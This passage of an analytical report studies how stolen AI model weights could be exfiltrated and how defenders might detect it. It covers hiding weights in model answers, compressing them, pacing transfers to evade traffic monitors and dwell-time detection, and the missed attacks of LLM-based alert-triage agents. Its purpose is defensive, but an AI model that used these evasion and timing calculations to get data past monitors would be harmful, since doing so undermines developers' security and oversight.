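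To defend against the poisoning they demonstrated on Abilene, Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues rebuilt the same type of detector in *Antidote* (2009) with robust statistics, which are less sensitive to extreme values. According to *A Survey on Resilient Machine Learning* (2017), poisoning has little effect on this version.

To protect its weights, a developer can keep two traffic baselines, a recent one to spot sudden changes and an old one, from a period it has checked, that it updates only with a reason. When traffic outgrows the old baseline, someone has to explain the growth, for instance by pointing to a matching rise in customer requests. This takes the security team a meeting every few months, and it removes most of the benefit a thief gets from raising traffic gradually. A thief can still take data slowly enough to stay within the error of a good baseline, but stealing a terabyte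 from a quiet server this way would take years.

### How far the file can shrink

The estimate that slow theft would take years assumes that the thief sends the full file. Brown and colleagues tested how much a thief could compress a stolen model. Most compression research aims to keep models fast and convenient to run, but a thief can compress further by accepting a file that needs considerable work before it is usable again.

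The tests used two small open-weight models from Alibaba, Qwen2-1.5B and Qwen2-7B, which have about 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. The table gives their MMLU scores after compression and recovery. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of subjects, on which random guessing scores about 25. The shrinkage is relative to the common format of 16 bits per parameter.

| Model | Bits per parameter | Times smaller | MMLU score |
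|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B | 16 | 1 | 56.5 |
| | 2.03 | 8 | 55.5 |
| | 1.15 | 14 | 54.9 |
| | 0.58 | 28 | 48.4 |
| Qwen2-7B | 16 | 1 | 70.5 |
| | 3.01 | 5 | 65.5 |
| | 2.26 | 7 | 61.2 |
| | 1.52 | 11 | 48.5 |

The main result is in the third row, which Brown and colleagues describe as 16-fold compression with a loss of 1.6 points. Their own figure of 1.15 bits gives a factor closer to 14. This lengthens the hiding time in the earlier example from about four days to under six, which hardly matters to the argument.

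The 7-billion-parameter model matters more. It lost 5 points when it was only 5 times smaller and 22 points when it was 11 times smaller. Brown and colleagues gave it a twentieth of the recovery effort they gave the smaller model, so the two are not directly comparable, and it might have done as well with more effort. But the 16-fold result has been shown on only one small model and has not been established for a model a thousand times larger.

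They also suggest that Meta's Llama-3-70B might shrink by a factor of 160, to a tenth of a bit per parameter. They base this on a measurement of how closely the compressed weights match the originals. For lack of resources, they did not test the compressed model's abilities, so whether it could still do anything useful is unknown. The same kind of measurement is their main evidence that larger models are easier to compress. A close match on average does not guarantee a working model, since a few badly placed errors might do disproportionate damage.

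Developers may also have done some of this compression already. Brown and colleagues note that companies commonly serve models at half or a quarter of their original size. A thief who compresses a file from 4 bits per parameter to 1.15 makes it about 3.5 times smaller, not 14. The accumulated evidence then falls by a factor of 12 instead of nearly 200.

Even that is a lot. At the quiet server, it reduces a hiding time of three years to about three months.

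### A thief who never changes the total

Unlike the thefts described so far, the one Brown and colleagues consider adds no outbound traffic. The attacker has already taken over an inference server and can read the weights, but has no physical access. The developer limits outbound bandwidth to what its users need and checks that every packet has the expected format, so the attacker hides pieces of the weights in the model's answers to accounts that the attacker controls.

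The time this takes in days is

T = (M × c) ÷ (E × N × s)

M is the size of the model in bits, and c is the fraction left after compression. E is the number of bits each user receives per day, N is the number of accounts the attacker controls, and s is the share of each answer that can carry hidden data. They assume the defender has a fixed chance p of discovering the attack each day, so the chance that an attack lasting T days finishes undetected is (1 − p)ᵀ.

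They assume a model with 1.8 trillion parameters (3.6 terabytes) and 100 million daily users, a p of 0.1%, and 32-fold compression. They also assume that the attacker controls 200,000 accounts and can use a tenth of the data each receives. The table applies the formula to three kinds of service.

| What the average user receives | Days at full size | Chance of success | Days after compression | Chance of success |
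|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 pages of text | 6,000 | 0.2% | 188 | 83% |
| Text and one image | 118 | 89% | 3.7 | 99.6% |
| Text, one image and 30 minutes of speech | 5.9 | 99.4% | 0.2 | Over 99.9% |

Compression makes the largest difference to the text service, where it makes an otherwise hopeless theft likely to succeed. With images or speech, the thief would probably succeed even without compression.

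A detector that watches total volume has almost no chance of catching slow theft. A model that writes ten pages a day for each of 100 million people produces 3 terabytes of output a day, and the hidden data is 0.6 gigabytes of that, or one part in 5,000. The hidden data also replaces part of the normal output instead of adding to it.

These probabilities depend heavily on p, the daily chance of detection, which nobody has measured. Brown and colleagues call its value highly situational and chose a low one because they expected attackers to adjust their activity to keep it low. If p were 1% instead of 0.1%, the compressed theft from the text service would succeed 15% of the time instead of 83%.

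A fixed p also means that sending data faster never makes an attack riskier, a limitation they acknowledge. Their formula therefore always favors hurrying, while the accumulated-evidence formula always favors waiting because it has no penalty for taking longer. Real thieves have reasons both to hurry and to wait, so their best pace depends on how quickly defenders find intruders by other means. The 32-fold compression is also optimistic, given that the smaller test model had already lost 8 points at 28-fold.

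### Making the weights harder to take or easier to trace

Brown and colleagues tried three changes to the weights themselves. The first was extra training to make a model harder to compress, which increased its compressed size by 3% to 10%. For a thief who sends extra traffic, the time needed to stay hidden grows with the square of that size. The theft would therefore take 6% to 21% longer, which is a small gain for the effort of retraining a model.

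The second defence targets slow theft by changing the weights at regular intervals, without changing the model's behaviour, so that pieces stolen in different weeks no longer fit together. But the researchers also found a way for an attacker to undo much of this. It worked easily on a single layer, though recovering a whole model at once was much harder. They judge the defence insufficient on its own.

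They favoured a forensic watermark, a hidden mark in the weights that records when and where the developer issued that copy. Adding it to a layer takes a fraction of a second, and they could still read it after training the model further. They did not test it against someone trying to remove it. A watermark cannot stop a theft, but if a stolen model surfaces, investigators can use the mark to identify which data centre's logs to search and for what dates. After a theft that lasted months, this would leave them far fewer logs to read.

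The table of services points to a cheaper measure that Brown and colleagues also recommend. A text model needs to send only text to the systems that turn it into images or speech. If the developer keeps those systems on other machines and limits their connection to the model, the thief can use only the text channel. In Brown and colleagues' example, that alone lengthens the theft of an uncompressed model from 6 days to about 16 years.

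## Do published false-alarm rates hold on real networks?

Sceptics and supporters of narrow detectors disagree most about the false-alarm rate, which in the weight-store example determined whether analysts would investigate nine false alarms a year or hundreds. Research papers often report accuracies above 99%, but these figures are weaker evidence for the supporters than they seem. Most come from a few public datasets of simulated traffic, and many looked much worse once someone checked the data or tried the detector on another network.

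### From a simulated air base to CIC-IDS2017

In 1998 and 1999, MIT's Lincoln Laboratory tested intrusion detectors for DARPA. Its staff simulated the traffic of a US Air Force base, mixed in attacks at recorded times, and gave the results to research teams, who could then compare detectors on the same data. In a 2000 critique, John McHugh objected, among other things, that the laboratory had never shown that its simulated background traffic would set off false alarms as often as real traffic does. A detector could have a low false-alarm rate in the test because the simulated users never did anything odd.

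KDD'99, a dataset made from the 1998 recordings for a data-mining competition, has been widely used, according to *Network Intrusion Detection*, a review of such datasets. About three-quarters of its records are duplicates, so a detector that recognises the few attacks with the most copies scores well overall. A cleaned-up version, NSL-KDD, fixes some of the problems with KDD'99 but contains the same traffic. It is still in use, and *A Hybrid CNN-LSTM Intrusion Detection Framework for Cybersecurity* (2026), a paper on protecting renewable-energy grids, reports 98.2% accuracy on it.

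The Canadian Institute for Cybersecurity released CIC-IDS2017 to replace datasets like these. It contains 2.8 million flows, each labelled as harmless or as one of 14 kinds of attack. Software imitated the habits of real users, and the attacks were made with real tools. Many researchers assumed the dataset was reliable until 2021, when *Troubleshooting an Intrusion Detection Dataset*, by Engelen, Rimmer and Joosen, re-examined the raw recordings and found errors at nearly every stage of the dataset's creation.

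One error was in the program that divides the traffic into flows. It closed each flow as soon as either machine signalled that it had finished sending, without waiting for the other to do the same. The last few packets then became a separate flow with the same label as the original, so a flow containing only the end of an attack's connection still counted as an attack. These leftover flows made up 25.9% of the dataset.

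The labels had a similar problem. The institute labelled traffic as an attack if it passed between the attacker's and the victim's addresses during set hours, whatever it contained. For example, in a botnet (a group of infected machines under one person's control), two out of three attempts to contact the controlling computer failed, but the institute labelled every attempt as botnet traffic. In another category, which made up 8% of the dataset, an outdated attack tool closed the connections it was supposed to hold open, so the attack did not work.

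### How bad data produces good scores

The botnet category shows how such errors affect a detector's score. Engelen and colleagues trained a standard classifier on the original data. The classifier was 99% accurate overall but caught only 45% of the botnet flows. The dataset had only 1,956 botnet flows, 0.07% of the total, so missing all of them would lower overall accuracy by less than a tenth of a percentage point. A classifier that called every flow harmless would be 80% accurate.

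Even the 45% detection rate was too high. When Engelen and colleagues reattached the leftover packets to the flows they belonged to, detection fell to 40% and precision fell from 92% to 79%. The leftovers had been easy to classify because of quirks in the attack tools that are unrelated to what an attack does.

The classifier also recognised botnet traffic partly by a packet that resets a connection, which meant it was detecting failed connections rather than the botnet itself. Connections on a real network fail for many harmless reasons, such as a server restarting, so a detector that relied on these packets would raise false alarms. It would also tend to miss an infected machine whose connections succeeded.

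After the researchers stopped counting failed connections as attacks, the detection rate for botnet flows rose to 99%, while overall accuracy stayed at 99%. But the classifier now relied partly on the absence of reset packets, which is hardly better evidence of a botnet than their presence.

A follow-up audit, *Error Prevalence in NIDS datasets* (Liu, Engelen and colleagues, 2022), reviewed both CIC-IDS2017 and its successor, CSE-CIC-IDS2018, and described creating such datasets as labour-intensive and error-prone. Researchers still report high scores on them. *From Detection to Response* (2026), for example, reports 99.84% accuracy on CSE-CIC-IDS2018. It also describes a false-alarm rate below 5% as critical to preventing alert fatigue among analysts, but a 5% rate on a million records a day would mean 50,000 false alarms.

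### Ten pitfalls in thirty papers

Dataset errors are only one way to get a misleading score. In *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (2020, presented at a leading security conference in 2022), Arp, Quiring and colleagues listed ten common pitfalls and checked for them in 30 papers from the field's four top conferences over the previous ten years. Two reviewers assessed each paper, a third settled disputes, and they decided doubtful cases in the paper's favour.

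Every paper had at least three of the pitfalls. The table lists the five most common and the number of papers in which each was at least partly present.

| Pitfall | What goes wrong | Papers affected |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling bias | The data do not represent the real problem | 90% |
| Data snooping | The detector learns from information it would not have in practice, such as later traffic | 73% |
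| Lab-only evaluation | Nobody tries the detector in realistic conditions | Over half |
| Unsuitable performance measures | The score hides what matters, such as false alarms when attacks are rare | Over half |
| Unsuitable threat model | The test ignores attackers who adapt to the detector | Over half |

The other five are wrong labels, misleading clues like those in the botnet example, tuning a detector on its own test data, failing to compare it with simpler methods, and the base-rate fallacy. Only four of the 30 papers were about network intrusion, so the percentages describe security research in general. Arp and colleagues also surveyed the papers' authors. The 49 who replied agreed with 63% of the findings on average, and 92% thought that lab-only evaluations were common in the field.

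To see how much the pitfalls matter, Arp and colleagues re-ran some published systems. One was Kitsune, a detector that computes 115 features for each network packet and feeds them to 13 neural networks. Its test data were two hours of traffic from a small network of three computers and nine household devices, during which malware called Mirai infected the network. Arp and colleagues compared it with a method that uses only one feature, the number of packets in each ten-second window. From clean traffic, they found the values Q1 and Q3, which a quarter and three-quarters of the windows fall below, and flagged any window outside these limits:

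lower limit = Q1 − 1.5 × (Q3 − Q1)

upper limit = Q3 + 1.5 × (Q3 − Q1)

At a false-alarm rate of 1 in 1,000, the simple method of counting packets caught 99.6% of the malicious packets and Kitsune caught 88.2%. The Mirai attack in the recording was so conspicuous that almost any method would have found it, and harmless traffic seemed to stop when the attack began. Arp and colleagues do not claim that counting packets would catch Mirai on a real network, where it would be a tiny part of the traffic.

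An AI developer that stages thefts to test its own detector can make the same mistake. If the dummy file always leaves at full speed, the detector will score well, but the developer will learn little about slow theft. Running a plain byte count on the same staged thefts would reveal this. If the byte count also catches them easily, the test can't justify a more complicated detector.

Another re-run tested two detectors of malicious Android apps. The usual datasets take most harmless apps from Google's store and many malicious ones from Chinese stores. When Arp and colleagues took both kinds from Google's store, one detector's detection rate fell from 96% to 85% and the other's from 88% to 73%. The first detector had been using the web address of Google's store as one of its five best signs that an app was harmless. Its accuracy fell only from 99.4% to 98.0%, so the problem would have been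 hard to see from accuracy alone.

### Training on one network and testing on another

The CIC-IDS2017 corrections concern how well a detector performs on the network it was trained on. Anyone who wants to use a published detector has the further problem that their network is not the one in the dataset.

Some recent papers appear to address this but do not. *A Hybrid CNN-LSTM Intrusion Detection Framework for Cybersecurity* has a section on cross-dataset generalisation, but it seems to train and test the detector separately on each dataset. *From Detection to Response* adjusted its training for each of its two datasets and presents the scores, 99.84% and 95.30%, as evidence of strong generalisation. Such scores are useful evidence that a method can learn more than one network, but they do not show how a trained detector performs when it is moved to another network.

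*Assessing Generalisation Capability of Machine Learning Models for Intrusion Detection* (2026) trained three models on one public dataset, UNSW-NB15, and tested them on another, TON_IoT, then did the reverse. In the first direction, one model caught only 5.41% of attacks, although most of its alarms were correct. The random forest, which had done best when tested on the dataset it was trained on, performed much worse on the other dataset in both directions. Part of the loss was due to the experiment's design, because the models could use only the seven features the two datasets shared.

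Other tests found smaller but still serious losses. *Cross-Domain Generalization Failure in Lightweight Intrusion Detection Models for IIoT Networks* (2026) reviews them, including one on three datasets from networks of industrial devices. In that test, models' macro-F1, which combines precision and detection rate and gives every category equal weight, fell by up to 30 percentage points when they moved from one dataset to another. Detectors that learn without labelled attacks, as most anomaly detectors do, also had substantial losses on average.

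An AI developer would avoid much of this loss by training on its own traffic, as anomaly detectors are meant to do. There is some evidence that learned detection can then work very well. Roelofs et al. (2024) trained a model to combine alerts from existing security tools at a company with more than 50,000 employees. It found all 592 known attacks and raised only 2 false alarms. But such a model cannot find an attack that none of the tools noticed, and no developer will have nearly that many examples of weight theft.

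Roelofs et al. got that result by measuring a detector where it was going to be used. A false-alarm rate from someone else's network, high or low, is a poor guide to the rate on one's own. As calculated earlier, a developer can test the rate on its own weight store within months, which is a better use of its security team's time than choosing between published scores.

### What analysts mean by a false alarm

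Security analysts who use detectors on real networks often say that nearly all their alarms are false. The most quoted figure comes from the title of *99% False Positives* (Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, 2022), which surveyed 20 practitioners and interviewed 21 at seven security operations centres, the teams that monitor an organisation's systems for attacks. In the survey, 14 of the 20 agreed that their tools often produce false positives, and two disagreed.

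The 99% figure is one interviewee's estimate. It also describes alarm precision, not the false-alarm rate, and precision can be very low even for an accurate detector, as Axelsson's example showed.

The interviewees also distinguished two kinds of harmless alarm. In a false alarm, nothing relevant to security happened. In what one of them called a benign trigger, the detector correctly found what it was designed to find, but the cause was legitimate. For example, one customer sold a type of table called a "drop table", and every sale raised an alarm because "drop table" is also a database command that attackers use. Alahmadi and colleagues conclude that most of the 99% were benign triggers and that the figure is a poor measure of how well the technology works.

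*CORTEX* (2025), a paper on using AI to sort alarms, cites Alahmadi and colleagues for false-positive rates "approaching 99%" and industry reports for rates of 40–45%. *Cry Wolf* (2020), a paper on experiments with analysts, gives a figure above 95%. These rates are hard to compare unless their sources define a false positive in the same way.

In *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, Yang, Chen and colleagues analysed 115.6 million network alerts from 2018 to 2022 at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications in Illinois, along with reports of the 11 successful attacks in that period. Benign triggers made up 49% of the alerts, at least 27% came from failed attacks, and about 0.01% were connected with a successful attack.

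That is still more than 11,000 alerts for 11 attacks, because one attack can set off hundreds. In one case, an intruder used a compromised server to try more than a thousand logins elsewhere, which set off 1,069 alerts. The network alerts could not have revealed 4 of the 11 attacks. The centre's nine security staff faced between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day, although from 2020 a router dealt with some of them automatically.

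Neither study is direct evidence about learned detectors. Only two of the 20 practitioners in the survey used tools based on machine learning, and the supercomputing centre's alerts came from rules. The centre also lets researchers connect from anywhere in the world, so it attracts far more failed attacks than a store of model weights would. Dark Reading's *SOC Teams* describes similar frustration in a survey by Vectra, where practitioners blamed their tools' false alarms for burnout and missed threats, but Vectra sells detection software and benefits from dissatisfaction with its rivals.

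For weights, benign triggers are probably the larger problem. Even a more accurate detector would raise an alarm when someone copies a whole model to a new data centre for a good reason, so the remedy is to register such copies in advance, as described for the weight store. Better rules can also help. *Ruling the Unruly* (2025) found that rules cause significantly more work if they do not limit repeated alerts or do not distinguish successful attacks from failed ones, and that a security centre could fix such rules without losing coverage.

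### Language models that sort the alarms

If most alarms are harmless, a company can add a second step, called triage, to investigate each one and pass on only those that look serious. Junior analysts usually do this job, but some companies and researchers are now giving it to AI agents, which are language models that can use tools such as log search.

Several tests of such agents are too small to mean much. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) reports a perfect score on six invented alerts. *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026) tested several models, including GPT-5, which dismissed all 30 harmless alerts and recognised 4 of the 5 real ones in one set drawn from CIC-IDS2017.

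In a larger test, Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (*From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, 2026) replayed four days of recorded activity from a simulated company network through ordinary monitoring software. They gave the agents 1,247 of the resulting alerts, 225 of which came from an attack. For each alert, the agent could search the surrounding logs before dismissing it or escalating it to a human. They tried five common ways of organising an agent's reasoning, all with GPT-4.1, a 2025 model.

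All five agent designs missed at least 40% of the attack alerts, and the worst missed 70%. The agents tended to dismiss an alert when their searches found nothing. One design dismissed 99% of attack alerts when no search had returned a record, compared with 30% when at least one had. Asking an agent to review its own decisions made the results worse. In one design, the review corrected 25 wrong decisions and changed 132 correct ones to wrong ones.

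Tsegai and colleagues then built a system in which one agent proposes a decision, another challenges it without seeing the first one's reasoning, and a third decides. The requirements for dismissing an alert are stricter than those for escalating it. The system missed 3.1% of attack alerts and escalated 12 of the 1,022 harmless ones, or 1.2%. It cost about 11 cents per alert.

The sample was easier to classify than it appears from these results. Two detection rules, both for web server errors, produced 220 of the 225 attack alerts and no harmless ones. Escalating only the alerts from those two rules would have caught 98% of the attack alerts with no false alarms, which is better than the three-agent system on both measures. The comparison is not fair, because nobody could have picked out those rules before seeing the labels, but Arp and colleagues recommend simple comparisons of this kind.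 In a second simulated network with different attacks, the system caught 19 of 20 attack alerts and wrongly escalated two harmless ones.

No AI developer appears to have published error rates for AI triage of its own security alerts. Anthropic plans to have AI search its development records, but the plan doesn't establish how many real threats the search would miss.

### When two filters multiply

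A second filter looks like a solution to the base-rate problem because the rates multiply. If the detector wrongly flags a share f₁ of harmless events and the second filter wrongly passes a share f₂ of harmless events, then

combined false-alarm rate = f₁ × f₂

In the earlier example, the detector that examined all of a developer's traffic raised about 365 false alarms a year. A second filter that passes 1.2% of them would leave about four. With one theft a year, precision would rise from 0.27% to about 18%. However, the second filter may also dismiss the theft, and it cannot recover one that the detector missed.

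The formula holds only if the two filters err independently, meaning that a harmless event that the detector flags is no more likely than any other harmless event to pass the second filter. Suppose instead that some of the detector's false alarms look like theft in every record, so the second filter passes all of them and 1.2% of the others.

| Share of false alarms that always fool the second filter | False alarms left per year | Precision with one theft a year |
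|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 18% |
| 5% | 22 | 4% |
| 20% | 76 | 1.3% |
| 50% | 185 | 0.5% |

If a fifth of the false alarms always get through, the second filter reduces them about fivefold instead of 85-fold.

The results of Tsegai and colleagues suggest that overlapping mistakes are common, at least between AI agents. If the five original designs had erred independently, about 9 of the 225 attack alerts would have slipped past all of them, but 26 did. Those designs all used the same model, but using a different model may not help much. On a sample of 300 alerts, the three-agent system made five mistakes with GPT-4.1 and five with Qwen3.5 9B, a small open-weight model from Alibaba. The two versions disagreed on only two alerts, so they must have shared four of their five mistakes.

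Three of the seven attack alerts that the three-agent system missed in the main test had log lines identical to harmless ones except for the time and a process number, so a filter that relied on those lines could not reliably tell them apart.

The detector and the second filter would probably share more false alarms at a weight store than they did in this test. The largest group of harmless alerts in the test was 433 successful email logins, most of which a second filter can easily dismiss. A well-tuned detector on a weight store would not flag anything so ordinary. Its false alarms would be events like a researcher copying an unfamiliar checkpoint at night, which an agent reading the same logs would also flag.

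Human analysts' judgement also depends partly on the detector. *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?* (Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese, 2026) reports a study in which 12 employees of a security centre judged real alarms from their own workplace. They judged 83% of the alarms correctly but could rarely give a correct reason. People also get worse at judging alarms when real attacks are rare. *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* (2023) describes an earlier experiment in which one group practised on alarms that were 52% real and another on alarms that were 12% real. When both groups then judged the same kind of mixture, the first group caught more attacks and raised fewer false alarms. A detector that produces hundreds of false alarms for each real one may therefore make its analysts less reliable.

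A second filter helps more if it has information the detector lacks. Tsegai and colleagues suggest giving agents access to account roles, approved maintenance work and records of planned changes. For weights, that information could come from a register of approved copies that another team keeps on a separate system, or from a phone call to the engineer whose account made the copy. An intruder who has taken over the account may fool both the detector and an AI that reads the same logs, but the engineer will know they didn't make the copy.

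## Is the intruder found before the transfer ends?

A company cannot recall stolen weights, so it has to notice the intruder and cut them off in the time the thief needs to move the file. Discovering the theft a day late helps investigators more than it helps the owner. A phone call to the engineer whose account made a copy can show whether an alarm is real, but it can help stop the theft only if someone makes it before the transfer ends. The best public evidence on how long companies take to notice and stop intruders comes from the firms they hire to investigate break-ins.

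### How long intruders stay

These firms measure dwell time, the number of days between an intruder's entry and discovery. Mandiant, an investigations firm owned by Google, publishes the median every year. Its *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) gives a median of 14 days for the cases it investigated in 2025, up from 11 the year before. It also reports that victims discovered the intrusion themselves in 52% of cases and learned of it from outsiders in 34%. In the other 14%, the intruders told them, often to demand a ransom.

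CSO Online's *Faster attacks and 'recovery denial' ransomware reshape threat landscape* (2026) gives Mandiant's median time to discovery as 9 days when the victim detected the intrusion and 25 days when an outsider reported it.

Espionage groups went undetected for much longer, with a median of 122 days. The median was the same for North Korean IT workers, who get remote jobs at foreign companies under false identities. Espionage cases involving BRICKSTORM, a backdoor that intruders install on network equipment where ordinary security software does not run, averaged 393 days. Many companies delete their logs after 90 days, so by the time they discover such an intruder, they no longer have a record of how the intruder got in.

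Unit 42, the investigations arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, measured how long intruders take from entry until data starts to leave. According to SecureWorld's *The Machine-Speed Mandate*, the fastest quarter of intrusions reached that stage in 72 minutes, down from 285 minutes a year earlier. Mandiant's median of 14 days, which measures something different, is 280 times as long. The two results are compatible because an intruder can take data within the first hour or two and remain undiscovered for weeks.

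### Whose intrusions these are

Both firms' figures cover only their own cases. Unit 42's come from more than 750 major incidents between October 2024 and September 2025, according to KBI.Media's *Palo Alto Networks Unit 42 Releases Global Incident Response Report 2026* (2026). A company that catches an intruder within an hour seldom needs outside investigators, so quick detections are probably underrepresented and the real median may be shorter than 14 days.

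The mix of cases also changes from year to year. Espionage groups made up 16% of the groups Mandiant observed in 2025, twice their share in 2024. ComplexDiscovery attributes the rise in median dwell time largely to this change, so the rise is weak evidence that defenders got slower.

The figures leave out intruders whom nobody has discovered, which is a more serious problem for estimating the risk to weights. Suppose 100 intruders get in, victims eventually discover 60, and half of those 60 are discovered within 14 days. The published median would be 14 days, although victims had found only 30 of the 100 by then. RAND's interviewees believed that most long-running state intrusions go undiscovered for years, so even 122 days may be an underestimate for the most capable thieves.

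Palo Alto Networks and Google also sell products that promise faster detection, so both have a commercial reason to emphasise how fast or stealthy attackers are. The 72-minute figure covers only the fastest quarter of cases. Palo Alto Networks' own summary, *2026 Unit 42 Global Incident Response Report* (2026), says only that it applies to "the fastest cases". Neither that summary nor the press coverage gives a typical time.

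### From a median to a chance of finishing

A median can give a rough estimate of a thief's chances. Assume that an intruder faces the same chance of discovery every day. If the median dwell time is m days, half of all intruders are still undiscovered after m days, a quarter after 2m days, and so on. The chance of finishing a transfer that takes T days without being discovered is therefore

chance of finishing unseen = 2^(−T/m)

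For a ten-day transfer, the formula gives a probability of 0.61 that the transfer ends before the intruder is found, using the overall median of 14 days (2^(−10/14)). Using the espionage median of 122 days, the probability is 0.94 (2^(−10/122)). The table shows the results for all four of Mandiant's medians.

| Which intrusions | Median dwell time | 1-day transfer | 10 days | 50 days | 200 days |
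|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discovered by the victim | 9 days | 93% | 46% | 2% | Under 0.01% |
| All | 14 days | 95% | 61% | 8% | Under 0.01% |
| Reported by an outsider | 25 days | 97% | 76% | 25% | 0.4% |
| Espionage and North Korean IT workers | 122 days | 99% | 94% | 75% | 32% |

The thief in the first section took a terabyte over 200 days, at 5 gigabytes a day. An ordinary intruder would almost certainly be found before then, but a spy would have about a one-in-three chance of remaining undetected. A one-day theft would usually succeed against any of these defenders unless they noticed the transfer itself.

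Dwell time starts at entry, whereas T starts when the transfer does. If the daily chance of discovery is constant, this difference doesn't affect the formula, because an intruder who has lasted a month is as likely to be discovered tomorrow as one who has just arrived. But the intruder must also go undiscovered while searching for the weights. An intruder who searches for 30 days has an 84% chance of being undiscovered when the transfer begins, and about an 80% chance of still being undiscovered when a ten-day transfer ends.

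A constant chance of detection is the weakest assumption, because intruders differ in skill. If nine in ten intruders go undetected for a median of 9 days and the rest for a median of 122, the median for the whole group is about 10 days. From that median, the formula would put the chance of a 200-day theft going undetected at less than one in 500,000. But about 3% of the group would last 200 days, nearly all of them from the skilled tenth. Using a single median for all intruders can therefore make slow theft look far harder than it is for the people most likely to attempt it.

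A median time to discovery of 122 days corresponds to a 0.57% chance of discovery each day. Brown and colleagues assumed a 0.1% daily chance for their hidden transfers, which corresponds to a median of nearly two years.

### The thief's best pace

The formula above, like Brown and colleagues', favours speed because it ignores how conspicuous the transfer is. The model below adds the risk that the transfer itself is noticed. It is an illustration rather than a published result, and nobody has tested it on real thefts.

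Let h be the daily risk of discovery for reasons unrelated to the transfer, such as a colleague noticing an odd account or the police calling. With a median dwell time of m, h is ln 2 ÷ m. Let the risk from the transfer itself grow with the square of the daily rate, as the accumulated evidence does. A thief who sends S gigabytes over T days sends S ÷ T a day and adds a risk of k × (S/T)² each day, where k measures how sensitive the defender is to extra traffic. Over the whole transfer,

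total risk = h × T + k × S² ÷ T

chance of finishing unseen = e^(−total risk)

Each additional day adds h to the total and takes away about kS² ÷ T². The thief does best where these are equal, which gives

best duration = S × √(k/h)

total risk at that duration = 2 × S × √(h × k)

For example, a spy with a median dwell time of 122 days (h = 0.0057) might steal a 1,000-gigabyte file from the busy service in the section on slow theft. There, a theft spread over 11 days had a roughly even chance of setting off a detector that adds up daily excesses, so kS² ÷ 11 is about ln 2 and k is about 0.0000076. The best duration is then 1,000 × √(0.0000076 ÷ 0.0057), or about 37 days. The last column of the table repeats the calculation for an ordinary intruder with a median dwell time of 14 days.

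| Transfer takes | Sent per day | Chance for a spy | Chance for an ordinary intruder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 1,000 GB | 0.05% | 0.05% |
| 5 days | 200 GB | 21% | 17% |
| 11 days | 91 GB | 47% | 29% |
| 37 days | 27 GB | 66% | 13% |
| 100 days | 10 GB | 52% | 0.7% |
| 200 days | 5 GB | 31% | Under 0.01% |

The spy does best by taking 37 days, and does 14 percentage points worse by taking 100 days and 45 points worse by taking five. The ordinary intruder does best by taking about 12 days.

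The defender can raise h by hunting for intruders, keeping logs longer and watching accounts more closely, or raise k by reducing the unexplained variation in traffic. Because the total risk depends on √(h × k), doubling either one cuts the thief's best chance of finishing undetected from 66% to 56%. To get that chance, the thief would finish in about 26 days if h doubles and about 52 if k doubles.

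Reducing that variation looks more worthwhile, because k is inversely proportional to the square of its standard deviation, σ. Halving σ quadruples k and cuts the spy's best chance to 43%. On the quiet server from the same section, where σ was a tenth as large, the theft most likely to succeed takes about a year and succeeds less than 2% of the time. On the busy service, shrinking the file by a factor of 3.5 shortens the spy's best duration to 10 or 11 days and raises the chance of success to 89%.

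In this model, an egress cap helps only if it makes the thief go slower than planned. A cap that makes the theft take at least five days does not affect a thief who planned to take 37 days, but it does stop one who would have taken everything in an hour. A cap that stretches the theft to 200 days cuts the spy's chance of success from 66% to 31%.

All this assumes that the detector keeps a running total across days. A spy who takes 100 gigabytes a day for ten days would have about a 45% chance of finishing undetected against a running total, compared with about 93% against the daily detector in the first section, with its threshold of four standard deviations. Keeping the total is therefore probably the easiest way to raise k.

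The inputs are also uncertain. Some of Mandiant's victims must have discovered intruders through unusual traffic, so adding a separate traffic risk counts part of that risk twice. The thief doesn't know h or k either, and may choose a pace far from the best one. But whatever the exact numbers, the most dangerous theft happens at an intermediate speed, as long as one risk grows with time and another grows with speed.

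### Fast, intermediate and slow theft

Thefts fall into three groups by speed, separated by the time staff need to answer an alarm and the time intruders typically go undiscovered.

| Speed | How long the transfer takes | What is most likely to stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Fast | Less time than staff need to act on an alarm, from minutes to about a day | An automatic block or an egress cap |
| Intermediate | Long enough for staff to act, but less than a skilled intruder's usual dwell time, from days to a few months | A running total of outgoing traffic |
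| Slow | Longer than that dwell time, so many months or years | Discovery for another reason, or the model going out of date |

*M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026), an announcement of Mandiant's findings by the firm's vice president, reports that criminals tend to work faster than spies. Some criminals specialise in getting into networks and pass their access to others, who steal the data or lock it up for ransom. The median time before the second group had access fell from more than 8 hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. An analyst who waits a few hours to investigate a minor malware alarm may therefore find that a different and more dangerous group has been inside for nearly all of that time.

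A fast theft can finish before a person has time to judge the alert. Suppose a detector checks traffic every hour and an analyst needs two hours to investigate, so up to three hours pass before anyone stops the transfer. A thief could copy a 1-terabyte weight file over an uncapped 100-gigabit link well within that time. If a cap limits the thief to 1 terabyte a day, only 125 gigabytes leave in three hours, which is an eighth of that file but enough for two copies of a small model like Qwen3-30B-A3B.

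A transfer at an intermediate pace avoids setting off the daily alarms and still finishes before most spies are discovered.

### When a slow theft stops paying

The stolen model also loses value during a slow theft. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026 and by late August was already delaying the release of a successor, Astra. A thief who started copying GPT-5.6 Sol on its release and took 200 days would finish in early 2027, by which time the model would be old.

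The model can include this loss. If the value of the weights halves every v days, then a theft that takes T days yields, on average,

expected share of the original value = 2^(−T/m) × 2^(−T/v) × (chance of escaping the traffic detector)

The loss of value has the same form as the risk of discovery, so it also gives the thief a reason to finish sooner. With v at 180 days, the spy's best duration falls from 37 days to 28. A 28-day theft yields about 58% of the original value on average, and a 200-day theft yields 14%.

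The half-life of a stolen model's value depends on what the thief wants. A rival company that hopes to sell a competing service needs a current model, so the value may halve within months. A criminal who wants a model without safeguards cares less about its age, because it can still do what it did when it was stolen. Even for this criminal, the theft is pointless once developers publish equally capable open-weight models.

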